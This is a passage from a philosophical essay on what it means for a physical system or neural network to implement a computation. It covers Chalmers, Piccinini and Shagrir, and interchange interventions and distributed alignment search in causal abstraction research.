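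According to Schiller, Godfrey-Smith's argument against CSAs is almost identical in structure. Chalmers can reply that each state on one part's list has to work with each state on the other parts' lists, including combinations that would never occur. Godfrey-Smith thought this requirement too strict, because parts wear out. A machine can implement the same automaton throughout its life even if a part in its new condition would not work with the other parts in their worn condition. This objection is fair for brains and vending machines, but a trained network with fixed weights does not age. Interchange interventions also create the kind of combination that Chalmers's reply requires.

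The obvious restriction would be that the states on a list must form a natural kind. Chalmers declined to use it against Putnam because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support the restriction. In *The Varieties of Computation*, his 2012 reply to critics, which Schiller quotes, he mentions naturalness and uniformity as constraints he had considered and left open. Uniformity would require a single kind of causal mechanism behind each transition instead of several.

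Schiller tries to make naturalness precise by counting two physical states as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing the pattern of possible runs or adjusting the sensors that read the outputs. He argues that the bucket fails this test because, if we swapped two of its "10 cents" states, the next coin would make different ripples and the engineer would have to rebuild the sensor.

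A reviewer of Schiller's paper objected that states which already produce the right behaviour will still produce it after a swap. This seems right for the bucket. If we exchange the complete state of the water, it will behave as it would have in its original place, and the sensor already handles those ripples. The test is more convincing in Schiller's example of a logic gate, where we replace one component and leave the rest of the computer alone, but this version is close to requiring that parts work in every combination. Schiller also limits the test to states within one system or very similar systems, because a component made of tin cans and string could perform the same function as a silicon one but would not fit in its place.

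Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argues that Chalmers's account is not general enough, leaves key relations unclear and fails to block the triviality arguments. Schiller reports Sprevak's point that each part of a CSA is itself a small automaton, with especially few restrictions on its inputs and outputs. If the list of physical states for a single part can be as miscellaneous as Putnam's, some of the original freedom returns at the level of parts.

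Sprevak also notes that the simple mapping account was already objective. Whether a suitable mapping exists doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but the account is trivial because one nearly always exists. He calls a theory realist if it explains implementation without mentioning beliefs or interests. A naturalness condition could therefore avoid triviality but make the account non-realist, if "natural" turned out to mean only "natural to us".

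### Where one part ends and another begins

Chalmers's definition is restrictive mainly because it requires each part to have its own region. Chalmers shows that without some such requirement, a CSA is no harder to implement than the corresponding automaton with unstructured states. We could define "the first part is 1" as the list of all physical states that count as 100, 101, 110 or 111, and define the other parts the same way. The clock and the dial would then implement the comparison again.

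But the requirement of separate regions is too strict for ordinary computers. With virtual memory, a computer stores a variable's value wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to the location, so the variable has no fixed region. Chalmers suggests that a weaker kind of independence might be enough, or a two-stage definition in which the machine implements a more complicated CSA that stands in the right mathematical relation to the simpler one. In a later reply, quoted by Schiller, Chalmers concedes that the spatial condition excludes some reasonable implementations along with the trivial ones.

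The problem is especially serious for neural networks. Suppose two neurons have activations u and v, which can take any values. The directions u + v and u − v might each carry a separate piece of information, but each involves both neurons, so Chalmers's rule would not count them as two parts. A looser rule would require only that a researcher can set each part to any value without changing the others. The two directions pass this test, but so do u and v + g(u) for any function g. The clock and the dial also pass, because their table has a cell for each of the eight combinations. A usable rule has to be stricter than this one and looser than Chalmers's, and Chalmers leaves open how far we can loosen the requirement of separate regions before the rule admits false implementations again.

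## A gate that reads as AND or OR: Piccinini's functional mechanisms

Two computational descriptions can fit the same device equally well, as Chalmers accepts. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire. The output is 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts counts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. If we swap the labels, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR.

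| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | 5 V counts as 1 (AND) | 0 V counts as 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The AND and OR readings both come from the same four rows of voltages, so no experiment on the gate favours either reading. Searle's point that nothing is a 0 until someone treats it as a 0 fits this gate well.

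The claim about equality can be relabeled in the same way. In the causal model that compares pairs, B₁ is 1 if A₁ equals A₂. If we swap 0 and 1 for both B₁ and B₂, each is 1 if its inputs differ. The rule for the output stays the same, since two values match exactly when their opposites match. So a researcher who reports an equality detector and another who reports a difference detector have found the same part. If a third researcher thinks the part compares A₁ with A₃, an interchange intervention can settle the disagreement.

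### Two ways to group the voltages

So far we have only changed names. Shagrir describes a gate where we also have to choose which voltages to group together. It responds to three ranges: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The order of the inputs makes no difference.

| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 (AND) | Medium and high count as 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
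| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Both groupings work for every combination of inputs, and neither needs a miscellaneous list like Putnam's. Shagrir combines this gate with a similar one that reads as either OR or XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. On one grouping, the pair adds two binary digits, with XOR giving the last digit of the sum and AND giving the digit to carry. On the other, the pair is two OR gates. He thinks engineers could build a double reading into an automaton of any size, but he does not claim that every system has one.

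Both readings of the three-range gate are true. The output is high exactly when both inputs are high, and it is low exactly when both inputs are low. The readings conflict only if the gate must really compute just one function. Philosophers want a single function because they want to explain what devices achieve. We can explain why a till gets its totals right by saying that the two gates add, but not by saying that they also form a pair of OR gates.

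### What Piccinini requires of a computer

Gualtiero Piccinini starts from what a device is for. In *Physical Computation* (2015), he treats computers as mechanisms, in the sense that biologists speak of the mechanism of digestion. We explain a mechanism by finding its components, what each one does, and how their organisation gives the whole its capacities. According to the definition that Shagrir quotes, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate vehicles by a rule that depends only on differences between portions of the vehicles.

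A function is what a component is there to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. *Does Computation Require Representation?*, a short outline of the account, equates functions with causal contributions to the goals of organisms, so an artefact has functions because it contributes to our goals. A rock lying in the sun has no function, so it is not a computer. A wall's function is to hold up the roof, but the molecular movements in Searle's example contribute nothing to that.

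A vehicle is a variable that the computer processes, such as the voltage on a wire, or one of that variable's values. In Piccinini's earlier work, two values are different because they affect the mechanism differently. Putnam's state A fails this test because nothing in the rock responds to s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as if they were the same. Searle likewise gave no reason to think that anything in his wall responds to its patterns of molecules as if they were letters on a screen.

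Vehicles must also be medium-independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that the rule refers only to certain ways the vehicles can vary, and that different physical materials can provide this variation. We could build the AND gate from gears or magnets. Digestion isn't medium-independent, because it requires particular chemical changes, and neither is holding up a roof, which requires a certain strength. A rock used as a paperweight gains a function, but that function depends on the rock's weight, so it isn't medium-independent either.

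In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) requires one general rule that links all the relevant inputs, and perhaps internal states, to outputs. This requirement excludes random number generators. It also excludes the rock and the wall, since neither reliably follows the program assigned to it.

That 2007 definition covered only strings of discrete digits, and Piccinini concluded at the time that most neural networks compute but some do not. His 2015 definition also allows continuous vehicles, and under it all neural networks compute. Shagrir points out that stomachs are mechanisms too, so only the requirements of function, medium-independence and a rule exclude systems that don't compute. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects that medium-independence either admits too many systems or, on a stricter reading, excludes neural computation.

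The account is also of limited help in dividing a network into parts, because Piccinini leaves it to the relevant scientists to identify a system's components. This is reasonable for hearts, but interpretability researchers disagree about whether a network's components are neurons or directions.

In later work, Anderson and Piccinini (2024) propose a condition that does not mention functions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, all the physical states that count as one computational state must be equally informative about the course of the computation, and no more informative than the computational state itself. Suppose a rock warms through four temperatures, which we label 0, 1, 0, 1. We can tell from the temperature whether the rock is at the first 0 or the second, but we can't tell from the label "0", so the labelling fails the condition.

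Applied to each variable separately, this condition also seems to exclude the lists of activation patterns for the pair-comparison task. Any pattern on the "A₁ equals A₂" list reveals all four inputs and hence the final output, but the value "equal" alone does not. The condition must not be so strict that it also excludes the hand-built network. There, "unequal" covers two patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which reveal which input was larger. Even this network would therefore fail if information about earlier steps counted. It passes if only information about later steps counts, because the next layer responds to both patterns in the same way.

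### Whether the explanation is causal

Geiger and colleagues treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, and they list Piccinini's 2015 book among the works that explicitly deny this. If they read him correctly, intervening on a network would seem to be the wrong way to test a computational claim on his account. But the passages Shagrir quotes from the book contain no such denial and seem to support the causal view. Piccinini calls computational explanation "a species of mechanistic explanation". Mechanistic explanations describe what the components do, and a component's function is itself a causal contribution.

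Piccinini rejects what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the causal account, on which computation is just the causal structure of a physical process. On that account everything computes something, a consequence Chalmers accepts. Piccinini can deny that causal structure is enough for computation and still hold that computations causally explain behaviour.

Mechanistic explanations are also constitutive, meaning that they explain a capacity by the parts that make it up rather than by an earlier event. The transistors in a gate make up its capacity to compute AND, whereas pressing a key causes an input. But the transistors also affect one another, and an intervention tests those effects. Piccinini most likely requires a constitutive explanation in addition to a causal one.

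Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis that leaves out the structure of the parts is only a sketch of a mechanism. By that standard, an algorithm that a researcher proposes based on a network's behaviour is a sketch, and finding the parts that carry out the algorithm would fill in the missing structure.

### Rival ways to settle the gate

Both truth tables are rules for the gate's voltages, so Piccinini's definition does not by itself select AND or OR. Shagrir reports Joe Dewhurst's answer that we do not need to choose, because the gate's table of voltages fully specifies its computation. On his view, whether to call the gate AND or OR depends on what the voltages represent, which does not affect which computation the gate performs.

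This has the awkward consequence that a gate running on different voltages would perform a different computation. Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids it by replacing the voltages with letters that stand for any physical states with the same roles. But on his view a two-range gate and a three-range gate never perform the same computation, even if each serves as the AND gate in an adding machine. Shagrir objects that if a factory made sensors that all worked by computing AND, we would still treat them as equivalent after discovering that some also distinguished a third range. Dewhurst admits that, taken to its extreme, his view might imply that no two systems perform the same computation.

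That would be a serious problem for claims about circuits. Activations vary continuously, so a full table of what affects what would be nearly as detailed as the network itself. The thirty networks that He, Wu and colleagues trained to track odd and even would probably each perform a different computation. Interpretability researchers want to be able to say that two such networks follow the same algorithm, but that claim would not be about computation.

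Piccinini accepts that one reading can be right in a given setting. To identify it, he looks at the task the gate performs in the larger mechanism and its environment, which he thinks we can describe without saying what the voltages mean. Suppose the three-range gate controls a lock that opens at 6.5 volts or more. The lock responds to low and medium in the same way, so we can use the AND grouping to predict when it will open. If the lock opened at 3.5 volts or more, we would use the OR grouping instead. An engineer can find the threshold by experiment.

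The wiring does not determine the labels, however. Suppose that two window sensors send 5 volts to the two-range gate while the windows are shut, and that an alarm sounds when the gate's output drops to 0. We can correctly call the gate OR, because the alarm sounds if either window is open, or AND, because the alarm stays silent only if both are shut. Piccinini's approach therefore helps more with choosing groupings than with choosing names. In a network, the later layers take the place of the lock, so whether two activation patterns count as the same value depends on whether the rest of the network responds to them the same way.

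Shagrir thinks that the content of the gate's states determines which function it computes. If low and medium voltages both mean "apple" and high means "orange", the three-range gate computes AND. If medium means "orange" instead, it computes OR. Only sameness and difference of content matter, so replacing apples and oranges with other things changes nothing. He grants that the gate *implements* both functions whatever its states mean, so content only selects which of the two it computes.

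Shagrir's answer is difficult to apply to the inside of a network. We decide what the inputs and outputs mean, but nobody assigns a meaning to the activations in between. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for a part to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. They also suggest that internal parts often get their content from their role in the algorithm. But we can't use a part's content to identify the algorithm if we must already know the algorithm to find that content, so Shagrir's answer would need a source of content that doesn't depend on the algorithm.

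Curtis-Trudel compares implementation to counting cards and holds that context decides how to group physical states. Engineers design modern chips around two stable voltages, one near 0 and the other around 2 or 3 volts, so they have good reason to group voltages that way. Which group counts as 1 is a convention, and some early electronic computers used the opposite one. The right grouping for a brain is an open empirical question, which researchers have to answer from behaviour and from what they know of the brain's structure. The same is true of a trained network. A grouping that suits chips may not apply to brains at all, and relative to that grouping brains do not compute. Curtis-Trudel accepts this drawback.

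A still more permissive approach keeps the simple mapping account but does not rely on the mapping alone to explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Schweizer among those who deny that the account would make computational theories of the mind empty. A defender can grant that a bucket of water implements the same program as a human mind. The bucket does not talk or make plans, so it shows no behaviour for the program to explain. A program explains something only once we tie its inputs and outputs to real events, such as questions and spoken answers.

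This approach works well for buckets, but not for the two ways of comparing pairs, which have the same real inputs and outputs. To choose between them, we would have to restrict what counts as carrying out an internal step, which the approach was meant to avoid.

### Whether training gives a circuit a function

Nobody designs an equality detector into a network, so if it has a function, training is the obvious source. On one common view of biological functions, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive, which is why animals have hearts today. Training similarly adjusts weights to reduce error, so if a circuit's effect on the output reduced the error, that effect is part of why the network has the circuit.

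Natural selection acts on populations that reproduce, while training usually adjusts a single network. More importantly, the error depends only on the outputs, so the two ways of comparing pairs reduce it equally well. Training strengthens whichever procedure the network has begun to use, so we would have to identify that procedure before we could say which function training gave it.

Piccinini's view gives less weight to history if functions are contributions to the goals of organisms. Suppose the picture happens to be slightly brighter in every training example whose answer is "same". A circuit that measures brightness would reduce training error, so on the historical view it has a function. But users want the network to compare shapes, and the circuit will mislead them once the pictures whose answer is "same" are no longer brighter. On Piccinini's view, it is doubtful that the circuit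 has a function.

The views also give different results for circuits that do nothing useful. Suppose one neuron, as a side effect of weights that serve other purposes, is active exactly when A₁ equals A₃, but never improves the output. Like the noise of the heart, it has no function on either view, so in Piccinini's sense it does not compute anything, even though it reliably tracks the equality. But engineers might use the neuron to monitor the network, as doctors listen to hearts. Without any change in the network, the neuron would then contribute to their goals and start to compute.

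A circuit might also reduce the error early in training and then lose its influence because the weights that carry its output shrink to zero. Its history might still give it a function, but it no longer contributes to anyone's goals. This differs from a circuit that is never active because no user supplies the input it responds to. That circuit can still have a function, just as a fire alarm does in a building that never burns. Piccinini has to allow that a part can have a function it isn't performing, since otherwise nothing could malfunction.

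An untrained network has random weights. If nobody uses it for anything, its parts have no functions on either view, so on Piccinini's account it does not compute. This conclusion does not depend on how the network works. Suppose its random weights happened to be identical to those of a trained network. Every intervention would have the same result in both. On the historical view, only the trained network's circuits would have functions, while on Piccinini's view the other network's circuits would acquire them once somebody used it. So if a test of implementation finds an algorithm in ordinary untrained networks, we can't defend the test by saying that those networks lack functions, because the test examines how a network works, not what it is for.

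Functions are more useful for saying when a network has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer that malfunctions and returns the wrong value of the function in its program. On the causal account, the computer has computed a different function, while on Piccinini's it has miscomputed. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar case, a network that follows the pair-comparison algorithm except that one unequal pair puts it in the state for "equal". Strictly, this network implements a slightly different algorithm without error. To say that it misrepresents the pair, we need a reason to prefer the original algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the original may be simpler, or that a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it.

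Training makes such corrections, but only by comparing the network's output with the right answer. It sets no standard for the steps in between, because nobody required the network to compare A₁ with A₂.

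## A network that compares pairs: causal abstraction as implementation

A trained network may still compare A₁ with A₂ on the way to its answer, even though nobody required it to. Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation gives a criterion for whether it does. The definition comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarises a detailed one.

Their main example is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and answers "yes" if both pairs match, such as two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if neither does. The answer is "no" if only one pair matches. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons and other primates have not managed it. Some researchers argued that the task requires a system that manipulates symbols, and that neural networks would not generalise in the right way. Networks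 have since learned to do it for objects that did not appear in their training. This success alone does not show whether they learned the procedure that psychologists had in mind, which compares the first pair (B₁), compares the second pair (B₂), and then compares the two results (C).

### A network built to follow the procedure

In the hand-built network, we know the answer because Geiger and colleagues chose the weights. It has four inputs, two layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first layer contains the two neurons described earlier and a matching couple for the second pair:

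h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let p stand for h₁ + h₂ and q for h₃ + h₄. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, p is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't, and q does the same for the second pair. The second layer holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts most of the other two:

y = ReLU(ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p) − 0.99p − 0.99q)

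We read an output of 0 as "yes" and anything above 0 as "no".

| Input | First layer | Second layer | Output | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

Geiger and colleagues print the last two output weights as 0.99, but the intended weights must be −0.99. With positive weights, the network would output 1.98 for two mismatched pairs, which means "no" and is wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) also gives a formula for a larger version of the network that subtracts the corresponding terms.

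On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the network outputs 0.01, or "no". For an interchange intervention, we run it on this input again but copy in h₃ and h₄ from the input 0, 0, 1, 0. The first layer becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and the output falls to 0, or "yes". The algorithm gives the same answers. On the first input, B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so C is 0. If we set B₂ to 0, its value on the second input, B₁ and B₂ match and C becomes 1.

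There are thousands of such swaps, but we don't need to try them all. The output depends only on p and q, each of which is 0 or 1, and the network gives the right answer for all four combinations. Any mixture of first-layer values from different inputs gives one of those combinations.

### What has to match

The definition of implementation has three stages, each of which uses the one before. The broadest is exact transformation. Call the network L and the algorithm H. Let Run(Lᵢ) be the values of all the network's variables after an intervention i. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i in a specified set,

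τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

If we intervene on the network, let it run and then translate the result, we must get the same result as if we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The maps must also match every intervention on the algorithm to at least one on the network. Putnam's lists for the rock would fail this requirement because they cover only a single run.

Constructive abstraction adds a restriction on how τ and ω work. We sort the network's variables into groups that do not overlap, one for each variable of the algorithm, and may leave some variables out. For each group, a map π turns the group's values into a value of the corresponding variable. In the hand-built network, h₁ and h₂ form the group for B₁, and their map is

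π(h₁, h₂) = 1 if h₁ = h₂, and 0 otherwise

The group for B₂ is h₃ and h₄, with the same kind of map, and C is 1 if y is 0 or less. These choices determine τ and ω. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation for exact transformation holds for this τ and ω.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that we can always make such a simplification by dropping some variables, merging others, and merging values. Here we drop the second layer, merge h₁ with h₂, and treat the patterns 1, 0 and 0, 1 as one value, "unequal", because the second layer responds only to the sum of h₁ and h₂. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) distinguish grouping values by their shared effects, as we do here, from grouping them by how earlier variables affect them.

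The map for B₁ gives a wrong prediction if we set both h₁ and h₂ to 1 while the second pair matches. Because h₁ and h₂ are equal, the algorithm predicts "yes", but p is now 2 and the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "no". No input produces this pattern, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by letting π be undefined for some values and by limiting constructive abstraction to interventions that reflect what happens on actual inputs. The claim that this network implements the algorithm therefore covers only recombinations of its normal states, not states it never enters.

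Even with this limit, the definition excludes the rival procedure, which compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄. All four first-layer neurons are at zero on both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0, but A₁ equals A₃ only on the first input. No re-expression of that layer's activations can therefore hold the result of comparing A₁ with A₃. Listing activation patterns worked for a network with a different pattern for each of the sixteen inputs, but it fails here because this network has only nine patterns.

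### Same, different and a change of notation

The formal definition also covers the relabelling that turns an equality detector into a difference detector. On the network's side, only π changes, from "h₁ equals h₂" to "h₁ does not equal h₂". We still intervene on the same neurons and copy in the same numbers, and the algorithm predicts the same output after every intervention. In the swap above, B₁ is now 1 and B₂ goes from 0 to 1, so they match and C is 1, as under the original labels.

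If we recoded only B₁, we would also have to change the last step, so that C is 1 when B₁ and B₂ differ. The algorithm would then use two kinds of comparison instead of one, but its predictions would be the same.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues hold that two causal models connected by a reversible map are in an important sense "two equivalent (and inter-translatable) descriptions of the same causal setup". This general principle supports treating all these versions as one algorithm. That is the right result for "same" and "different", but the principle also covers maps that do far more than rename values.

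### Variables that appear only after re-expression

Sometimes a network holds the right variables but spreads each of them over several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes AND for two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two inner neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

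h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network adds h₁ and h₂, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. It is right on all four inputs. To test the guess that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second, we run the network on 0, 1 but replace h₁ with its value from 1, 1. If the guess were right, the network would now treat both inputs as 1 and output "true". But h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 0.94, so their sum is 1.54, which is less than 1.8, and the network outputs "false".

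If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, we recover x₁ and x₂. We then swap x₁, rotate the pair forward again, and let the network finish. The sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true". Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this procedure a distributed interchange intervention. The network already encoded both variables, but each was spread across the two neurons.

The last stage of the definition allows for this. An alignment map is a reversible function that re-expresses the network's variables, and τ(L) is the network described in the new variables. H is an abstraction of L under such a map if

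there is a τ in the class 𝒞 such that H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L)

So we choose new coordinates and then group and simplify as before. Geiger and colleagues say that L implements H when this condition holds for a suitable class 𝒞, such as all rotations. They leave open which classes are suitable.

A harder example shows how much depends on that choice. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two inner variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if A₁ equals A₂. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output C copies D₂. No variable in the circuit compares A₃ with A₄ separately, and D₁ has no effect on the output.

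We can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise. On every input, B₂ is 1 exactly when A₃ equals A₄, and C is 1 exactly when B₁ equals B₂. The map is reversible, since we can recover D₂ by checking whether B₁ equals B₂. Under this map, the circuit becomes the algorithm that compares pairs.

An intervention on B₁ has to change both D₁ and D₂. To set B₁ to 1, we fix D₁ at 1 and replace D₂'s rule with "1 if A₃ equals A₄". Geiger and colleagues describe these replacements but label them as setting B₁ to 0. To set B₁ to 0, we would fix D₁ at 0 and replace D₂'s rule with "1 if A₃ differs from A₄".

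On the input 0, 0, 0, 0, D₁, D₂ and the output are all 1. According to the algorithm, replacing B₁ with its value on 0, 1, 0, 0 should change the output to 0. Replacing only D₁ leaves the output at 1, because nothing depends on D₁. If we use the map instead, we read off B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 1, change B₁ to 0, and translate back. Since B₁ and B₂ now differ, D₂ has to be 0, and the circuit copies that 0 to the output. The prediction comes true, but we compared B₁ with B₂ ourselves when we translated back, and the circuit only copied the result.

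A rotation could not do that step, because it forms weighted sums, and no weighted sum of B₁ and B₂ is 1 when they match and 0 when they differ.

This also gives us a better test for a mere change of notation. When we recode "same" as "different", an intervention that sets one variable still sets one variable. But when we replace B₁ and B₂ with D₁ and D₂, setting one of the old variables can mean rewriting the rules for two of the new ones. So a reversible translation between two models isn't enough to make them the same algorithm.

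Geiger and colleagues require interventions under a map to behave like ordinary ones. If we set two different variables, the order must not matter, and if we set the same variable twice, the second setting must override the first. The interventions on D₁ and D₂ meet both conditions, so this requirement does not exclude the circuit. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the circuit implements the algorithm, though they doubt that this would explain much.

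### What researchers found in trained networks

Nobody can tell by looking at a trained network's weights which rotation, if any, will reveal an algorithm, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find one. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions to reserve for each inner variable. A program then starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer, makes many swaps in the rotated coordinates, and compares the network's outputs with those the algorithm predicts. It gradually adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed. In a related method that the Stanford AI Lab describes, researchers instead fix the mapping and train the network until it behaves as the algorithm predicts, which gives the network a structure it may not have had before.

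The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means every intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, guessing scores about 0.5.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on the pair-comparison task, with each object represented by a random list of numbers instead of a single 0 or 1. The networks were perfectly accurate, including on objects that were not in the training data. The researchers then tested three proposals about the inner variables. The best scores in the first layer were as follows:

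| Proposed inner variables | Best rotation | Single-neuron match closest to a learned rotation | Search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

With a rotation, the network matches the algorithm that makes both comparisons, though the match is poor without one. The second proposal is the same algorithm with B₂ left out, so it doesn't compete with the first. The third does, since a procedure could store the first object and leave all the comparing to the last step. That procedure gives the same outputs as the others, but no rotation raised its score much above chance. So the test can distinguish procedures that give identical outputs, at least in networks of this size.

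The evidence that single neurons don't match is less complete. The search tried only groups of neighbouring neurons and missed better matches. It reached 0.60 for both comparisons, while the single-neuron arrangement closest to a learned rotation scored 0.73. Other arrangements may score higher still. The rotation scores are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three runs and come from the same data used to find the rotation.

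In the second layer, the best score for both comparisons fell to 0.67, and in the third it was about 0.5. One likely reason is that the network has begun to combine the two comparisons in these layers, so each pair no longer has a separate result that can be swapped. A claim that a network compares A₁ with A₂ therefore has to specify the layer.

### A relation or two stored words

A perfect score does not show what a part contains. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model they had further trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. If the sentences contain "not", the implication runs the other way. The proposed algorithm works out whether the differing word in the first sentence implies its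 counterpart in the second, checks for a negation, and reverses the result if it finds one.

After a rotation, this algorithm scored 1.00 in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. That layer might contain a variable for "the first word implies the second", or it might contain the two words, from which later layers compute the relation. Swapping in another pair of words changes the relation in either case, so both possibilities predict the same outputs, and the score can't distinguish them.

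To separate them, the researchers searched the dimensions that supposedly held the relation for a second rotation that would let them replace the first word alone. If the dimensions held only "implies" or "does not imply", there would be no word to replace. In BERT, the score was 0.97 or 0.98, so they concluded that the apparent relation was a data structure containing two words. In the pair-comparison networks, the same kind of test scored about 0.51. Those networks kept the result of the comparison, and the researchers found no sign that the same dimensions held the first object's identity.

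This is good evidence that the pair-comparison networks compute an abstract relation of sameness. It also shows that one network can correctly match two algorithms that differ in detail. BERT's ninth layer determines whether the first word implies the second, just as the prices on a shopping receipt determine the total even if nobody has added them up. But the first score could not establish whether BERT has already computed the answer at that layer.

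Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran a control on untrained networks with random weights. In small networks, no rotation did better than chance. But the score rose when the layer had vastly more neurons than the input's sixteen dimensions, because a larger layer gives the search more accidental structure to exploit. They took the control as a check that the method cannot construct new behaviour from random structure. The results from small networks support this, but those from large ones suggest that it is true only up to a certain size.

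### Why rotations

The choice of rotations rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, or as subspaces spanned by several directions. If the hypothesis is true, a rotation is enough to align a network's variables with an algorithm's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) relies on the same idea to apply the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model, and lets the program learn how many dimensions each variable needs.

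Geiger and colleagues cite studies that found directions of this kind for arithmetic, sentiment, recalled facts, grammar and the truth of statements. The rationale for the hypothesis is that a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the rest of the network can easily use information that lies along a direction. Neuroscientists give a similar reason for looking at linear patterns in brain activity.

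Some small networks are exceptions. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a string of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the string as a distance along that direction. If a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay on the same line, so no rotation could separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such non-linear variable in a pretrained large language model, but most of the studies looked only for linear ones.

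Englberger and Dhami also point out that a layer may hold more concepts than it has dimensions. Three concepts can each have their own direction in a plane, but the three directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so we cannot treat the concepts as three independent coordinates. A rotation does not fit this case because it always gives as many coordinates as there are neurons.

For such reasons, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues do not want to build the linear hypothesis into the definition. They would accept any reversible map whose new variables we can set independently, and use experiments to determine which variables are useful. That keeps the theory general but readmits maps like the one from D₁ and D₂ to B₁ and B₂.

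### When a part represents sameness

With this definition, we can check the three conditions that Geiger and colleagues set for representation: information, use and the possibility of error.

In the hand-built network, h₃ and h₄ carry information about whether the second pair matches, because they are equal exactly when it does. The network uses this information, since changing h₃ and h₄ changes the output. An interchange intervention tests both whether the information is present and whether the network uses it. A correlation tests only whether it is present, so it cannot rule out a component like D₁, which always indicates whether the first pair matches but could be removed without changing the circuit's outputs.

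We can also make the network misrepresent a pair. The correct answer for the input 0, 0, 1, 1 is "yes", but if we copy in h₃ and h₄ from 0, 0, 1, 0, they indicate a mismatch and the output is "no". We caused that error, but if a network departs from the algorithm on its own, we again need a reason to prefer that algorithm to a slightly different one that fits perfectly, and the accuracy score isn't one. If a trained network scores 0.97, the remaining 3 per cent of swaps might be errors in the network or errors in our description of it.

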